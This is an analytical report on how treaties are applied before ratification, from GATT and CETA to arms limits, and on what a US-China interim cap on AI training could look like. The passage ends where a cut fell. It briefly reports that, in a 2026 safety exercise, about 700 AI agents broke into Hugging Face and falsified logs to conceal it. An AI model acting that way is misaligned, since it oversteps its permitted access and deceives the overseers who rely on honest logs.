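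Even so, GATT produced the habits and institutions that supporters of early application hope for. Its membership grew from 23 to 128, and its members completed eight rounds of negotiations and developed a procedure for settling disputes. Its secretariat formally worked for the interim commission set up to prepare for the organisation Congress had ignored. When the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened on 1 January 1995, it took over the secretariat's staff and many of GATT's practices.

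The members also decided in December 1994 that the old GATT would end a year after the WTO began, so a country that stayed out would lose trade benefits it had enjoyed for decades. Congress approved American membership that month, by 288 votes to 146 in the House and 76 to 24 in the Senate. Provisional application probably made it easier to neglect the 1948 treaty and to write the 1994 one, but it did not put pressure on governments to ratify until they had agreed to end it.

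### The EU and Canada

The Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) between the EU and Canada falls partly within the member states' powers, so all 27 must ratify it. The two sides signed it in October 2016. The European Parliament approved it in February 2017, and provisional application began that September.

*Ratifying the Canada–European Union Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* (2025), a HillNotes research note from Canada's Library of Parliament, reports that an estimated 90 percent of the agreement is in effect and that its committees meet regularly. The parts not in effect include investor protection and a court to hear investors' claims against governments, which have been among the most disputed parts of the deal. Governments therefore received the popular parts without the national vote they would have to hold to get the unpopular ones.

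Ratifications slowed sharply, according to HillNotes's list. Seven of the present members ratified in 2017, three in 2018, three in 2019 and two in 2020, followed only by the Netherlands in 2022 and Germany in 2023. This pattern fits the case for waiting, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the most eager governments went first and the rest would have been slow anyway.

The aftermath of a rejection is better evidence. The Cypriot parliament voted against CETA in July 2020 and the French Senate rejected it in March 2024, yet provisional application continued. The EU's member governments had stated in 2016 that it would end only if a state gave "formal notification" that its failure to ratify was "permanent and definitive", and then "in accordance with EU procedures". These probably require a decision by at least 15 states representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Cyprus never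 sent a notification. A parliament can therefore reject the agreement without hurting its country's exporters, so opponents have little reason not to vote against it, and supporters have little reason to ratify it quickly.

Lawrence Herman, a Toronto trade lawyer, told CHEK News that the agreement "is in effect in every real way" and that he did not expect all the members to ever ratify it. The EU has also been reluctant to press them. In November 2026 Canada's envoy, Jonathan Wilkinson, revealed that Brussels had removed a line about ratification from a summit statement (The Canadian Press, *Brussels removed talk of ratifying Canada trade deal in EU summit text*, 2026).

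Ratification started moving again in 2026. Slovenia's parliament approved the agreement in September, leaving nine states still to ratify, according to 24ur's *Državni zbor potrdil ratifikacijo trgovinskega sporazuma Ceta s Kanado*. The Slovenian economy ministry argued that a country so dependent on exports needed stable rules and access to distant markets. Hungary's new government introduced a ratification bill at the end of November (The Canadian Press, *Hungary's new government tables legislation to ratify EU trade deal with Canada*, 2026). The change of government in Hungary and worry about trade elsewhere seem to have mattered more than nine years of provisional application, though that may have reassured some doubters.

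### The EU and Mercosur

The European Commission split its agreement with Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, members of the South American trade bloc Mercosur, into two agreements to avoid another wait for 27 parliaments, as Dimitrakos explains in *The Haunted EU-Mercosur Agreement* (2026). The broader partnership agreement still needs approval from every member state. The interim trade agreement has essentially the same trade obligations but needs only the EU's own approval, including the European Parliament's consent. It will lapse when the broader agreement enters into force.

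On 21 January 2026, days after the EU-Mercosur agreements were signed, the European Parliament voted 334 to 324 to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether they were lawful. This suspended the Parliament's decision on consent, and the court may not answer until early 2028, according to MercoPress' *El acuerdo UE-Mercosur, seis meses después* (2026). Without provisional application, the referral could have delayed the whole deal for two years. But the Commission went ahead with provisional application, which the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026) notes was a departure from the EU's usual practice, and the interim agreement has applied since 1 May.

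Poland asked the court to suspend early application until it ruled on whether the decision behind it was legal. It argued, among other things, that allowing the practice would encourage EU institutions to repeat it. On 29 September the court's vice-president refused, because Poland had not shown that serious and irreparable damage was likely (Court of Justice of the EU, *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland's application*, 2026). The court has not yet ruled on the decision's legality. A parliament can stop a treaty awaiting ratification simply by withholding its vote, but an opponent of a treaty that already applies may have to prove imminent harm to a judge.

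The agreement is meanwhile gaining supporters. The law firm Steptoe reports in *EU-Mercosur Interim Trade Agreement* (2026) that Brazilian exports benefiting from the lower tariffs were 21 percent higher between May and September than a year earlier. But a tax adviser quoted by MercoPress complained that the legal uncertainty prevents companies from planning. Firms that fear an adverse ruling in 2028 will hesitate to build factories or sign long contracts, the commitments that would make them fight for ratification. It is too early to tell whether the European Parliament will resent the Commission's decision enough to refuse consent. Parliament's referral came five weeks before that decision, so it cannot have been a reaction to it.

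### The boundary between the United States and Cuba

The United States and Cuba signed a maritime boundary treaty on 16 December 1977, when they did not have full diplomatic relations. They agreed to apply it provisionally for two years from 1 January 1978. President Carter sent the treaty to the Senate, which has never voted on it. The two governments instead extended the provisional application by exchanging notes every two years. Gómez-Robledo lists extensions from 1979, 1981, 1983 and 1985, and they continued long after that.

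Gómez-Robledo cites this treaty as an example both of governments that want to build trust and of governments accused of evading their legislatures. Both descriptions seem fair. Coast guards and fishing crews know whose waters they are in, and the boundary has survived several very hostile periods. But a Senate vote on the treaty would have become a vote on relations with Cuba, and presidents were able to avoid it with each exchange of notes.

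An end date on an interim arrangement does not make a legislature support the full treaty. The two-year limit created no pressure to ratify because the executive could renew the arrangement alone. When US provisional membership in the International Seabed Authority lapsed in 1998, the president could not renew it, but the Senate still did not consent to the treaty.

### What researchers have measured

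No study turned up that compares how quickly states ratify treaties with and without early application. Such a comparison would be difficult, because governments do not choose treaties for early application at random. Mik reports one view that they use it when they consider ratification either almost certain or very doubtful. If so, the near-certain cases would make early application look helpful and the doubtful ones would make it look harmful, whatever its real effect.

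The closest evidence concerns Russia's six-month deadline for sending provisionally applied treaties to the Duma. Karandashov, Ryzhov and Smirnova (2016) examined 143 treaties whose texts Russia had settled between 2010 and 2014 and then applied provisionally. By May 2015, the government had sent 76 of them to the Duma, 41 of them late, and four more were overdue. Most of the other 63 did not need to go to the Duma.

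The share of late submissions fell from 69 percent for treaties from 2011 to 42 percent for those from 2012, when a Constitutional Court ruling drew attention to the practice, then rose to 57 percent for those from 2013. Some treaties reached the Duma on the day officials settled the text, so the delays were not inevitable. The study supports the suspicion that a government hurries less once a treaty is already being applied. But the study measures when treaties reached parliament, not when parliament approved them, and it has no comparison group of treaties that Russia did not apply provisionally.

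### Leaving with an advantage

Trade deals and boundaries also last because a country seldom gains by leaving them. A country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs, and one that disowns a boundary starts a dispute. Arms limits are more fragile because a government may gain an advantage by leaving first.

An interim limit increases this risk because its drafters usually cover what they can agree on quickly and leave the rest unrestricted. SALT I capped launchers but not the warheads on them, and the test moratorium did not cover preparations for new tests.

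A simple example shows when leaving pays. States A and B freeze their missile numbers while their legislatures consider a full treaty, but the freeze does not cover missile factories. Mutual restraint is worth 2 points a year to A in money saved and danger avoided. A expects it to last three more years, so staying is worth 6. If A leaves, restraint ends. A then gains 6 points a year while it is ahead, and nothing once B has caught up. Leaving therefore pays if

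6 × (years ahead) > 2 × (years of restraint lost)

With three years to lose, A gains by leaving only if its lead would last more than one year. At the start, B could match any build-up within six months, so leaving would bring A only 3 points. During the freeze, A enlarges its factories without breaking any rule, until B would need 18 months to catch up. Leaving would now bring A 9 points.

| Situation | A's lead if it leaves | Leaving | Staying | A's better choice |
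|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the freeze | 6 months | 3 | 6 | Stay |
| After A enlarges its factories | 18 months | 9 | 6 | Leave |
| Larger factories, 12 months' notice required | 6 months | 5 | 6 | Stay |
| Larger factories, no notice, ten more years of restraint expected | 18 months | 9 | 20 | Stay |
| Larger factories, 12 months' notice, only two more years expected | 6 months | 5 | 4 | Leave |

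A notice period helps because B can begin to catch up while A is still bound. In the third row, A gets 2 points from the year of notice and only 3 from the six-month lead that remains. This assumes that B uses the year well and that A does not enlarge its factories further during it.

The last two rows connect this risk with the argument about ratification. When A expects a lasting treaty, even a long lead is not worth what it would lose by leaving. When the treaty seems unlikely to pass, the same government, with the same factories, does better to leave, even after a year's notice. An interim limit that lets legislatures postpone their vote indefinitely can therefore weaken governments' reason to stay in it.

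The points are invented, and no government could estimate them with any confidence. The example also assumes that B does not react to what A does. If B can see A's factories growing, it may leave the freeze before A does, or it may enlarge its own factories, which costs money and revives part of the race that the freeze was meant to stop. Under a cap on AI training runs, data centres would correspond to A's factories.

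## What governments have agreed on AI, and what draft AI treaties say about timing

As of early December 2026, the major AI powers have not agreed on any limit on AI, so they have none to apply early. The United States and China have promised to talk about AI and to warn each other about dangerous incidents, and their presidents have reportedly agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of this restricts what either country may build. Caps on training appear only in drafts by researchers and campaigners, and most of these drafts would end a cap when the science allows it rather than on a set date.

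### The incident channel and the dialogue

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

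The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Instead, each government published its own statement, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 25 September, the White House announced that the countries had "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's statement, published a day later, is almost identical but calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and refers to "AI incidents".

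Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence," but researchers use the term for systems that far surpass humans at nearly every task. Under the researchers' definition, the American text would set up a channel for incidents involving systems that do not yet exist. Nobody reads the text that way, so the difference is harmless for now, but in a treaty one side could argue that a limit on "SI" did not cover its current models.

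These are matching statements, like the ones that kept the SALT I limits in place after 1977. In 1977 each government promised to stay within numerical limits, but in 2026 they promised to talk and to pass on warnings.

The channel also needs rules before it can do much. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster Voice of America that both countries would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other, and probably assign technical staff to handle the reports. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was one likely trigger for a notification. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,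 and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government would have good reason to report an accident, because the other side might mistake it for an attack, but would be unlikely to report an attack of its own.

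In arms control, committees and data exchange have usually started before ceilings took effect, so a channel and a dialogue are a normal place to begin. But the committees that met early under the conventional forces and Open Skies treaties were preparing for limits and inspections already written into those treaties. The American and Chinese officials have no such text to prepare for.

According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent listed four aims for the dialogue before leaving for Shenzhen in November: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and setting up the direct channel. Xinhua's report on the presidents' meeting of 19 November, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions neither a round of the dialogue nor the opening of the channel. Xi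 called for closer coordination against AI risks, and the two sides agreed to write an action plan for their relationship as a whole, rather than one specifically for AI.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

The day after the meeting, Bessent described a more specific agreement between the presidents in a CNBC interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, he said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

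These are different commitments, because a machine that chose a supply convoy's route by itself would break the rule about any military decision but not the rule about major operations. Even the narrower rule is unclear about what a human has to do. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech news site volny.centrum.cz, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. One approval at the start of a campaign could cover thousands of targets that no human had looked at.

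VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Xinhua reports only that Xi wants AI to remain "under human control" and does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

An oral promise can bind a state. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given orally to a Danish diplomat, which it could do because there was a record of what the minister had said. The only public evidence of the Shenzhen understanding is an American official's summary, in two versions, of what a Chinese president accepted. It is therefore safer to treat the understanding as political, and China has not publicly confirmed even a political commitment.

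In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more military activity but be much harder to check. Satellites that can count missile silos cannot show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation before approving it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine. He added that China's army wants AI because it would speed up its decisions.

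### Joint guardrails, and promises made by companies

On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), the White House didn't say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The three-power declaration on nuclear risks from the same summit was equally vague. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win. KJZZ mentions pressure at home from a series of technology outages, which led him to replace the White House cyber director, and from voters' opposition to new data centres.

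The AI commitments with deadlines come from companies. In September six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls to keep its models from entering other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and a committee of each company's board is to try to meet to review compliance.

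An American president can arrange such an accord without Congress because companies join voluntarily, but they can withdraw just as easily. No Chinese developer has signed, and the accord does not cap training. It could help with an international limit by getting companies used to outside auditors before any treaty requires them.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth ratification came on 10 March, the convention would enter into force on 1 July.

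The convention's requirement for entry into force is much easier to meet than that of the nuclear test-ban treaty, which needs ratification by 44 named states. No single government can block the convention, so there is little need to apply it early, and it contains no clause on provisional application. A party can also leave easily, since its denunciation takes effect after three to four months.

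Negotiators could choose such a low number because the convention does not ask states to accept limits in exchange for limits on others. It requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which Norway can do regardless of what China does. It excludes national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and sets no limit on training. China took no part in the negotiations. The United States signed under Biden, but a signature alone binds it to very little.

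If negotiators used the same formula for a cap on AI training, five countries with no large AI developers could bring it into force, and the cap would restrict almost nobody. A useful cap would have to require ratification by the United States and China, so it would again take a long time to enter into force.

### The senators' letter and the case against a deal

On 23 September, as Xi arrived, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington State and 16 colleagues wrote to Trump. *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, describes the letter as calling for a formal US-China agreement on developing, testing and using the most advanced models. The passages it quotes are more cautious. In them, the senators "support this dialogue" and ask for talks on oversight, human control of autonomous systems and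 "technological verification of any agreed upon terms".

The seventeen senators who signed this letter are about a quarter of the 67 needed to approve a treaty when all senators vote. They would be a larger share of the votes needed to pass a joint resolution. Their request for verification may matter more than their number. In 1972 Senator Jackson used a non-binding amendment to tell the president what the Senate would expect from the next treaty. This letter is a similar warning, but it carries much less weight.

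Before the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Afterwards he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the American lead was a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

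That is a good argument against slowing down alone or sharing technology, but a weaker one against a limit that binds both countries, because a freeze tends to favour whoever is ahead when it starts. However, inspectors might learn something about American models while checking China's compliance, and Chinese researchers could keep improving their methods under the cap. The case for refusing therefore depends on how much verification would reveal and whether a cap would preserve a lead or let it shrink.

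Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that the September results might already be close to the most that the US-China relationship can accommodate. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe that it can catch up, so neither has much reason to stop. The "joint guardrails" could be evidence against his view if they turn out to contain substantive commitments.

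Analysts who commented after Shenzhen were no more hopeful. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, says in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". According to the article, an American rule tightening China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the presidents met. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, expects that meeting to bring stability rather than big progress.

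None of these analysts claims that a deal is impossible in principle, only that the two governments do not yet think they need one. Eisenhower offered a test moratorium in 1958 after several years of public pressure, and the interim deal with Iran in 2013 followed several years of sanctions. A serious AI accident could change the governments' minds faster, and they would then probably use a text that already exists.

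### A halt until it is safe to continue

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence.

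The draft sorts new training runs by size, measured in computing operations:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need the coalition's approval, and it monitors the run.
- Below 10²², developers need no approval.

Existing models would remain in use, but many of them were trained with more compute than the cap allows. By the paper's estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The European Union's AI Act treats a model as a possible systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations.

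The low cap is a problem for an interim arrangement. Governments have applied arms limits early when the limits let them keep roughly what they had. Under this cap, governments would not have to destroy anything, but their leading developers would have to stop training successors to their current products. The cap is therefore closer to the test moratorium of 1958 than to the freeze on missile launchers.

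#### How much a developer could do before ratification

A rough calculation shows how much a delay would matter. Suppose an H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training. A cluster of 10,000 such chips, which is modest by the standards of the leading developers, performs 10¹⁹ a second. The time it needs to reach the cap is

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours.

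In the 303 days between New START's signing and its entry into force, the same cluster could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for a training run 260 times the cap. If the draft bound nobody until ratification, every developer would have a strong reason to train above the cap before then, as the American weapons laboratories had to test in the weeks before the 1958 moratorium.

The draft would also ban keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. By the same arithmetic, 16 chips would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only a week to reach 10²², the level at which a developer needs approval. Small hidden clusters are therefore a minor threat during an interim period of about a year. The main concern is large data centres, which are hard to hide.

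#### Starting in stages

Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely chips are to spread and AI systems are to speed up their own development, which would make monitoring harder. They therefore want the measures ready before political leaders decide to act, and describe a staged approach that builds up to the full agreement.

As with past arms treaties, some of the work could begin before ratification. Governments could exchange lists of data centres and chip stocks on signature, as they did with missile bases in 2010. Inspections would have to wait longer, because inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to chips owned by private companies, and a government would usually need a law to grant that access.

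#### Duration and leaving

The halt would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. Somebody would have to decide when that condition is met. The agreement's Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China as members, and either could probably prevent the other from declaring the problem solved. Legislators who might accept a one-year pause because it has an end date would not have that reassurance here.

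Under this draft, the coalition gathers chips into monitored facilities but leaves them intact, so a government that withdrew and expelled the inspectors could start a prohibited run the same day. By contrast, when the Soviet Union scrapped a missile launcher, it needed months or years to build another. Other governments would see the expulsion at once, but they would have little time to respond unless the departing state had to give long notice and keep the inspectors in place until the notice period ended.

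The draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up, so a bilateral interim limit could last a year or more before other countries' developers became the main worry. Trump has claimed a larger American lead, of a year or more, but there is no agreed way to measure the lead.

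### A pause that depends on audits

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that would let AI development continue at first but require developers above a compute threshold to accept audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

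Governments could start applying much of this proposal quickly. Several, including Britain, Japan and the United States, already have safety institutes or similar bodies, and the paper recommends measures that can begin immediately alongside a structure that can adapt to research. Audits also resemble the data exchanges that governments have been most willing to begin before ratification. But the power to pause would be difficult to apply early in the United States. A president cannot give a network of institutes authority over private companies just by signing a treaty, and would need Congress to act or the companies to consent. The network also could not pause a Chinese developer unless it had a Chinese member with real authority at home.

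The time it takes to prove an AI system dangerous or safe matters as much as the time it takes to ratify a treaty. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. He therefore wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted a treaty, would instead require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe.

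If governments have to prove danger, training continues during the months that a trial takes, whereas if developers have to prove safety, training stops until they do. Putting the burden on developers makes a limit work from its first day, but nobody can yet prove that a powerful model is safe, so in practice it would be close to a ban.

### Keeping a threshold up to date

Scholefield and colleagues also review earlier proposals, which disagree widely about the compute threshold. Miotti and Wasil chose 10²¹ operations, while the campaign group PauseAI chose 10²⁵, ten thousand times more. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a framework convention that uses levels of risk instead.

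| Proposal | What would stop a training run | What could change or end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | A compute cap of 10²¹ operations | A meeting in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | A risk that counts as "unacceptable" | Adequate safety and control mechanisms |
| Scher and colleagues | A compute cap of 10²⁴ operations | A safe way to build superintelligence; the parties can also adjust the cap |
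| Scholefield and colleagues | An audit that finds unacceptable risk | New research, which the treaty's structure is meant to absorb |

A compute cap needs regular revision because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. After t years, a run at the cap C produces what would have needed

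C × 3ᵗ

operations at signature. After New START's 303 days the factor is about 2.5. After five years, the time the EU took to ratify its trade agreement with South Korea, it is 243. A cap of 10²⁴ that entered into force five years after signature would then permit models as capable as those that needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations when the governments signed.

If the cap were reviewed once a year, it could fall behind by a factor of three between reviews. AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would limit the gap to about 20 percent. But a treaty's review body normally begins work only when the treaty enters into force, so nobody would have authority to lower the cap during ratification. Negotiators could apply the provisions on the review body from signature, as the parties to Open Skies did with their commission,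 or write a schedule of falling caps into the treaty. A schedule would not require meetings, but negotiators would have to guess the rate of progress in advance.

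## A twelve-month interim limit on AI training, step by step

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the computing that anyone may use to train a single AI model, and to keep the cap for twelve months while they negotiate a full treaty. This example is only an illustration. No government has proposed such an agreement, and the numbers are hypothetical. Its main terms are:

- Neither country allows anyone on its territory to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations.
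- The total for a model includes the computing spent on any earlier model that the developer used as its starting point.
- The cap covers the armed forces and intelligence agencies as well as companies.
- Each government gives the other a list of its large computing sites within 30 days.
- The agreement ends after twelve months unless both governments renew it, and either can leave earlier on four months' notice.

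In this example, the largest American models are just below the cap and the largest Chinese models are somewhat further below. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a cap a thousand times lower. A cap near the present maximum is more like the arms limits that governments have accepted before ratification, because nobody has to give up anything when it takes effect.

Without the rule about earlier models, a developer could train a model up to the cap, declare it finished and continue training it under a new name.

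### The day of signature

The cap starts on signature, because a delay would invite a rush like the one before the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests. A developer with 500,000 H100 chips, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would reach the cap in

10²⁷ ÷ (500,000 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days.

If the developer learned of the deal seven weeks ahead, it could finish a model twice the permitted size before the cap began. Negotiators can reduce the incentive to do this by also banning the use or release of any oversized model whose training began after the talks became public.

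They also have to decide what happens to a training run already in progress. SALT I let each side finish the launchers it was building, but the same exception here would give a much bigger advantage, because a developer would end up with a model stronger than anything its competitors could train for a year. The example therefore has no exception. A developer that has to stop at the cap can save the partly trained model and resume if the agreement lapses, so it loses time but not most of its work.

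Even short delays matter to AI companies. In November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A cap that stops all of them at the same point would hurt each one less than stopping alone.

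The agreement binds the two governments, and it restrains a company only where that company's government already has the power to do so. An American president can write the cap into federal contracts, but no statute clearly lets him forbid a private training run, so he would need the companies' consent or a new law. The Chinese government already decides which chatbots companies may release to the public, so it would probably find the cap easier to enforce.

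Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be better to regulate at home first and then extend the rules abroad. A president who regulated at home first would already have the legal power to implement the cap when he signed it.

### Declaring the large sites

Within 30 days, each government lists every site with computing power equal to 10,000 or more H100 chips. For each site, it gives the location, the owner, the number and type of chips, and the electricity supply.

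The size of the cap determines how small a site the governments can ignore. To reach 10²⁷ operations within the year, a developer would need at least

10²⁷ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips.

A site with 10,000 chips would need more than three years to reach the cap. Someone who wanted to break the cap within twelve months from unlisted sites would therefore have to hide and link at least four. Scher and colleagues set the limit for unmonitored sites at 16 H100s because their cap is much lower. A high cap permits stronger models but leaves far fewer sites to monitor.

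The lists also have to include sites under construction. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months, and that the fastest completed expansion of a leading data centre took about four months. A site that is empty at signature could therefore hold a working data centre by the time the governments decide on renewal.

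### Which checks could start at once

Each government could start some checks without the other's help, but the more revealing checks need people, laws or equipment that are not yet in place. The starting times in the table are rough estimates.

| Check | Could start | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of buildings, cooling and power lines | On signature | What the chips are computing |
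| Chip sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers | On signature | Chips bought through intermediaries |
| Exchanged lists of sites | Within 30 days | Sites left off the list |
| Regular company reports on how they use their chips | After one or two months | False or misleading entries |
| Audits of those reports by an independent body | After three to six months | Computing that never enters the company's records |
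| Foreign inspectors inside data centres | After a year or more, since they need legal access | Little, if they can stay |
| Tamper-resistant devices on the chips | After several years | Older chips without them |

In the first weeks, the two governments could count sites fairly well but could not tell what the chips were doing. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the first step in monitoring is to determine whether chips are training new models or running existing ones.

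#### Company records

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how company reports could work. A company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours it took, who started it, and the model or data involved. It sorts the jobs into groups, such as serving customers, safety research and making models more capable, and publishes the totals every two weeks. The company also describes a random sample, perhaps 30, of the projects it did not classify as making models more capable, so that outsiders can judge whether it sorted them honestly. An independent auditor checks the result.

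Their scheme measures how a company divides its computing, but a large training run would also be visible in the same logs. A two-week interval is short enough to catch one in this example, because even a developer with 500,000 chips needs 23 days to reach the cap.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would fail against companies with a strong motive to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that let 6 percent of a company's computing escape notice, a developer with 500,000 chips could hide the work of 30,000. Those chips would need about 386 days to reach the cap, three weeks longer than the agreement lasts. A developer with a million chips could reach it in about half that time, so the checks would have to improve as companies grew.

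#### Auditors and inspectors

An auditor may be unable to share the evidence it sees. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to protect secrets that could help competitors. If the Chinese government received a report like this, it would have to trust the American auditor's judgment without seeing that evidence.

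Foreign inspectors would provide better assurance but raise the same worry about secrets. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the United States once rejected a method for verifying the ban on biological weapons over concerns about proprietary information. Permanent inspectors at the gates, like those at the Votkinsk missile factory under START I, would have a harder job at a data centre, because a server full of AI chips fits in a van. They could still help at chip factories, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

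Inspectors with full access would probably arrive too late to matter in a one-year agreement. Negotiators could use the year to test inspection methods at one volunteer site in each country, as the Open Skies parties did with their trial flights.

### Renewing or leaving

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from a limit on AI. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest project of this kind took about four months, so the members would have time to respond before the data centre opened. Four months is fairly short. In a study he cites, only 28 percent of the 86 international agreements had shorter notice periods.

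Both parties already have their data centres, so if one gave notice, the other would need the four months mainly to prepare a large training run of its own.

In a one-year agreement, a government gains nothing by giving notice of withdrawal after the eighth month, because the agreement would expire before the withdrawal took effect. The example therefore sets the renewal decision at the end of the eighth month, so that a government that refuses to renew gives the same four months' warning as one that withdraws.

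The drawback is that everyone would know four months ahead that the cap would lapse. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to end will use the remaining time to prepare for a larger effort, and that companies will concentrate their lobbying on the renewal vote. A later decision would leave less time for these preparations but also give less warning.

#### The American lead

In Washington, the main argument about renewal would probably be over China's progress during the year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones. In the example, American developers reach the cap immediately while Chinese developers can still train larger models than before, so the American lead would shrink.

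The loss might be smaller than it appears. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not learn from American models, methods and data. If American companies stopped producing larger models, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and they are also short of chips. The article concludes that the United States would lose some of its lead by slowing down alone, but probably not all. A shared cap should be safer for the United States than slowing down alone, because it would also keep China from passing the American level by using more computing.

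### Three legal forms

The two governments could put the same one-year cap into effect in three ways.

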